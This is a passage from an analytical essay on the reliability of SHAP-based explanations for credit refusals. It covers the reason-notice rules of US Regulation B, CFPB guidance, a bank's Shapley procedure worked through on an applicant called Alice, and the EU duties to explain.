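Comparing the exact ranking with the random list would show whether the order matters for the task. If it does, comparing the short run with and without its certificate would show whether people use the warning. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) has a suitable format. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion with a SHAP explanation, and then chose again without learning who was right. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 tasks in the first round, so the researchers could observe how people responded to both good and bad advice.

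To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%, the experiment would need about 1,100 reviews per condition, and more if each person reviews many cases. Detecting the same improvement on the cases the model gets wrong would take about 5,500 reviews per condition if the model is wrong in a fifth of cases. Including more of the model's errors would reduce that number, but it might make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. It would be better to recruit more people and give each of them a realistic mix of correct and incorrect predictions.

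This would still test only people who review other people's cases, whereas Alice needs the ranking to decide what to change before she applies again.

### Whether to use post-hoc explanations at all

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black-box models and use models that are interpretable by design. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. A lender with a model this simple can read the reason for a refusal from the rules, without SHAP or a certificate.

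One objection to Rudin's case for interpretable models is that they sometimes predict less well, as the linear models did in the freight study. Another is that people do not necessarily make better use of them. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices using a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens the claim that transparency improves decisions, but it does not justify using a black box with SHAP. Rudin's case is hard to answer if a lender can find an interpretable model that is just as accurate.

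Sebastian Bordt, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg proposed in 2025 that researchers treat explanations as statistics. A mean summarises a dataset in one number, and nobody expects it to describe everything about the data. A Shapley value likewise summarises a complicated function, and its user has to know what it measures. Treating explanations this way would prevent many of the errors that Kaur and colleagues observed. The proposal also fits the finding by Shanklin and colleagues that nobody can judge whether an explanation is faithful without first deciding what it is meant to describe.

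A well-defined answer may still be useless to the person who receives it. A fraud analyst wants to know whether a purchase is fraudulent, and a doctor wants to know when to overrule the model, but SHAP provides neither answer. Most participants in the 2026 experiment already knew about Shapley values, and the explanations still did not make them more accurate. The statistical view is right about how to read a SHAP score, but applying it would often mean choosing a different statistic or running the model on the specific change the user has in mind.

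Hwang and colleagues recommend treating the output of one SHAP run as a single draw from a distribution and reporting several runs together. Their best argument is Alice's case, where either of her two lists alone looks as authoritative as a stable one, and the problem is visible only after a second run. They also warn that putting a standard deviation next to each score is not enough, because readers can't tell whether it is large.

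However, several rankings on one screen would take longer to read, and a single ranking already slowed the fraud analysts down. Much of the variation is also noise that the lender could remove with more computing, so showing it to the applicant makes sense only when that computing is too expensive. The lender can also learn more from the repeated runs by averaging them. Averaging five independent runs cuts the noise by more than half, and the spread between them roughly shows which ranks are still uncertain.

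## The reasons given for refusing credit

Since a 1976 amendment, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 has required US lenders to give applicants the main reasons for refusing a loan. Shanklin and colleagues describe two purposes behind this requirement. A lender that must explain its refusals is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reasons can correct an error or make a stronger application next time. If a machine-learning model made the decision, the reasons given are in effect a top-K set of features.

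### Specific and accurate reasons

Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires lenders to give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a consumer group, explained in a letter to members of Congress that a lender can't just tell applicants they fell short of its internal standards or its qualifying score. But the reasons need not be detailed. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), says in its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

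The reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. If an application passes the model but a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, so even exact SHAP scores for the model would be the wrong source. The interpretation sets no number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

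Lenders have long used scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The interpretation describes two ways to choose reasons from a scorecard. In both, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average. One method uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who got 20 points for income and 15 for length of residence. Among applicants who only just passed, the average scores are 35 and 32, so the shortfalls are 15 and 17, and length of residence is the main reason. Among all applicants, the averages are 45 and 28, so the shortfalls are 25 and 13, and income is the main reason. The regulation allows either method, so the lender could give either main reason for the same refusal.

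For a scorecard, these shortfalls are marginal Shapley values with the sign reversed, and the two averages correspond to two choices of background data. A lender that uses SHAP should therefore rank factors by their signed SHAP values, not their absolute values. A gradient-boosted model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender also needs a rule for dividing joint effects among the factors. The interpretation allows any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of its two examples, but it doesn't explain how to apply the examples to a model without factor scores.

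### Where the regulator's guidance stands

The CFPB issued two circulars on complex credit models. Circular 2022-03 stated that lenders must give applicants accurate reasons for refusing credit, however complicated the model is. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample notice unless the reasons on it were specific and accurate for the case. The checklist includes stock reasons such as "Insufficient number of credit references provided".

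Neither circular is in force. The CFPB (2025) withdrew many guidance documents on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, an article by the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the CFPB's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center still described both circulars as rescinded, but argued that their reasoning remains valuable because the CFPB withdrew them in bulk and not on their merits.

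Lenders no longer have an explicit official statement about AI models, but they must still give applicants accurate reasons, because the regulation and its official interpretation require them. A separate change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center, under the new rule the Act does not cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, and a lawsuit seeks to overturn the rule. Shanklin and colleagues note that the change left the notice requirements in place.

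Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used in refusing them credit, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

In 2022 Vijayan Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a way to choose reasons with Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender first groups the model's features into factors it can name in a notice, so several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history". The lender then chooses a reference profile that the model would approve.

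Baseline Shapley compares the applicant with a single reference profile and divides the difference in their log-odds of default among the factors. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The refusal notice names the k factors with the largest shares.

To see what this ranking assumes, Shanklin and colleagues rewrote it as a faithfulness test. For a notice N that names k factors, the score is

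$$\text{Faith}(N)=\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\!\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here s is the log-odds of default, and D is a random group of factors drawn with KernelSHAP's weights. The test resets the factors in D to the reference's values, then correlates the fall in s with the share of the notice's reasons that were in D. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the notices with the highest correlation are exactly those the bank's procedure selects.

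They find good grounds for choosing a reference close to the pass mark. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant when it approved others, and one of the regulation's two examples uses applicants who only just passed. An applicant who wants to qualify also needs to know how far she fell short, which a comparison with an excellent borrower does not show. The procedure allows such a reference, including the point on the decision boundary closest to the applicant. However, Nair and colleagues' own illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

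The law does not settle how to treat joint effects. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, missed payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's credit limit) raise them by 4, but only when they occur together. The Shapley rule splits this 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a two-reason notice lists missed payments and inquiries. That notice has a correlation of 0.69 on the test above, compared with 0.43 for one listing history and utilisation. Yet correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either missed payments or inquiries. If the utilisation figure were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

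Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always be better. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for this applicant. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking must justify using shares of responsibility to choose which reasons it gives. This seems right, and the regulation offers little support for that choice, since it doesn't require the lender to report shares.

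### Alice's refusal, step by step

Suppose Alice applies to a lender whose model uses these four factors. A clean profile has a risk score of 0, and the lender refuses anyone above 6. Alice has all four problems and scores 9.5. The lender has decided in advance to name two reasons.

The reasons in Alice's notice depend on the reference she is compared with. Compared with the clean profile, her notice lists missed payments and inquiries. But one approved applicant has both, along with a long credit history and low utilisation, and scores 5.5. Compared with that applicant, Alice falls short only on history and utilisation, so the notice lists those two. Each list is exact for its reference. Either would pass a rank certificate, which would not show that the other reference gives a different list.

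Averaging over a group avoids depending on one person, but the result then depends on who is in the group. Suppose half of the approved applicants resemble the one above, and the other half have only a short history and high utilisation, which gives them a score of 4. Alice's factors then get 1.5 for missed payments, 1.25 for inquiries and 1 each for history and utilisation. If the software represents the group with 100 randomly drawn applicants, history and utilisation will outrank inquiries in about 14% of draws. A certificate can guard against this only if its standard errors account for the random draw of applicants.

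A lender that follows the bank's procedure, with one reference profile and only a few factors, can compute exact scores and needs no certificate. Sampling noise in estimated scores becomes a problem if the lender scores dozens of separate features or averages over many profiles.

Suppose Alice's four scores, measured against the clean profile, have independent standard errors of 0.2. The regulation doesn't require the reasons to be in order, so the lender only has to certify the top two as a set. The smallest gap between the top two and the other factors is 0.5, between inquiries at 2.5 and the two factors at 2. This gives a p-value of 0.077, so the set fails at the 5% level. Reducing the standard errors to 0.15, which takes about 1.8 times as many samples, lowers the p-value to 0.018.

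Even with exact scores and a fixed reference, the lender still has choices that can affect the top reasons. It could treat history and utilisation as one factor, "use of credit", which would score 4 and displace inquiries from the list. It could also explain the refusal instead of the risk score, by setting the output to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The Shapley values would then be 5/12 each for history and utilisation and 1/12 each for the other two, because Alice's score can't exceed 6 without the joint effect.

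| What the lender explains | Reference | Reasons in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Clean profile | Missed payments, inquiries |
| Risk score | Approved applicant with missed payments and inquiries | History, utilisation |
| Risk score, with history and utilisation as one factor | Clean profile | Use of credit, missed payments |
| The refusal itself | Clean profile | History, utilisation |

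Every row of the table would pass certification. The regulation requires the principal reasons for the refusal, which favours the last row, but its examples measure shortfalls in points, which is closer to explaining the risk score. A combined factor may also be too vague. In Circular 2023-03, since withdrawn, the CFPB warned against broad reasons that obscure the specific ones, and a lender would be unwise to assume that such reasons are now acceptable.

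Researchers can leave an uncertified ranking unresolved, but Alice's lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it can't leave the reasons blank. The lender can draw more samples, using one of the corrections described earlier for repeated testing, or calculate the scores exactly. It could also list all four factors, but listing only three wouldn't work because history and utilisation are exactly tied for third place, and only chance would decide between them.

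Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be accurate, which is a form of faithfulness, but does not mention stability. Accuracy still depends on some stability across repeated runs, because a lender whose reasons change with the sampling will send some applicants a wrong notice. A certificate is therefore useful evidence that the reasons are not the result of noise, though the law doesn't require one.

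Suppose the lender refits its model and the joint effect of history and utilisation grows from 4 to 5.2, so that each now scores 2.6 and outranks inquiries. A certificate for the old model can't detect this change. Caraker and colleagues describe the same problem with income and debt-to-income ratio, and object that the notice then depends on the randomness of training.

That is a fair criticism of the lender's modelling, but it does not make the notice inaccurate, because the notice has to describe the model used to refuse Alice, not an average over retrained models. The practical risk is that the lender explains the wrong model. It may first send only a notice of the right to receive reasons, and if it has updated the model by the time Alice asks, its software may use the new model to explain a refusal based on the old one. The lender should keep the old model, the reference data and the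 application together.

**What Alice can change.** Suppose Alice receives the notice that names missed payments and inquiries. The table shows what the same model would do if she applied again:

| Change | New risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 6.5 | Refused |
| No recent inquiries | 7.0 | Refused |
| Neither missed payments nor inquiries | 4.0 | Approved |
| Low utilisation | 5.5 | Approved |

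The notice directs Alice to two problems when paying down her cards would have been enough. Its scores are exact, and it would qualify for a certificate. As the theorems on recourse suggest, the lender can find the easier route only by running the model with the changes applied, and it could send her the result with the notice. If her utilisation figure was wrong, a right to see all the data, like Colorado's, would help her more than a better ranking.

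### European duties to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling the person to what extent different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

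The words "actually applied" require faithfulness, much as the words "actually considered or scored" do in the United States. The ruling doesn't require an explanation to stay the same after the model is retrained. Its suggestion to explain how different data would have affected the decision suits Alice better than a list of reasons, because a lender following it could tell her that lower utilisation would have led to approval, which a SHAP ranking alone would not show.

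The EU's AI Act classes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The article implies that explanations must be faithful, since one that named the wrong elements would defeat its purpose, but it sets no test of faithfulness and does not mention stability. These duties were originally to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring.

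Article 13, one of those requirements, comes closest to addressing stability. It requires a system's provider to tell the companies using the system about known or foreseeable circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Caraker and colleagues argue that SHAP rankings that flip when a model is retrained are such a circumstance, at least when auditors use them to look for discrimination. Even if a court agreed, the provider would only have to disclose the instability to the lender, not remove it, and Alice might never hear of it.
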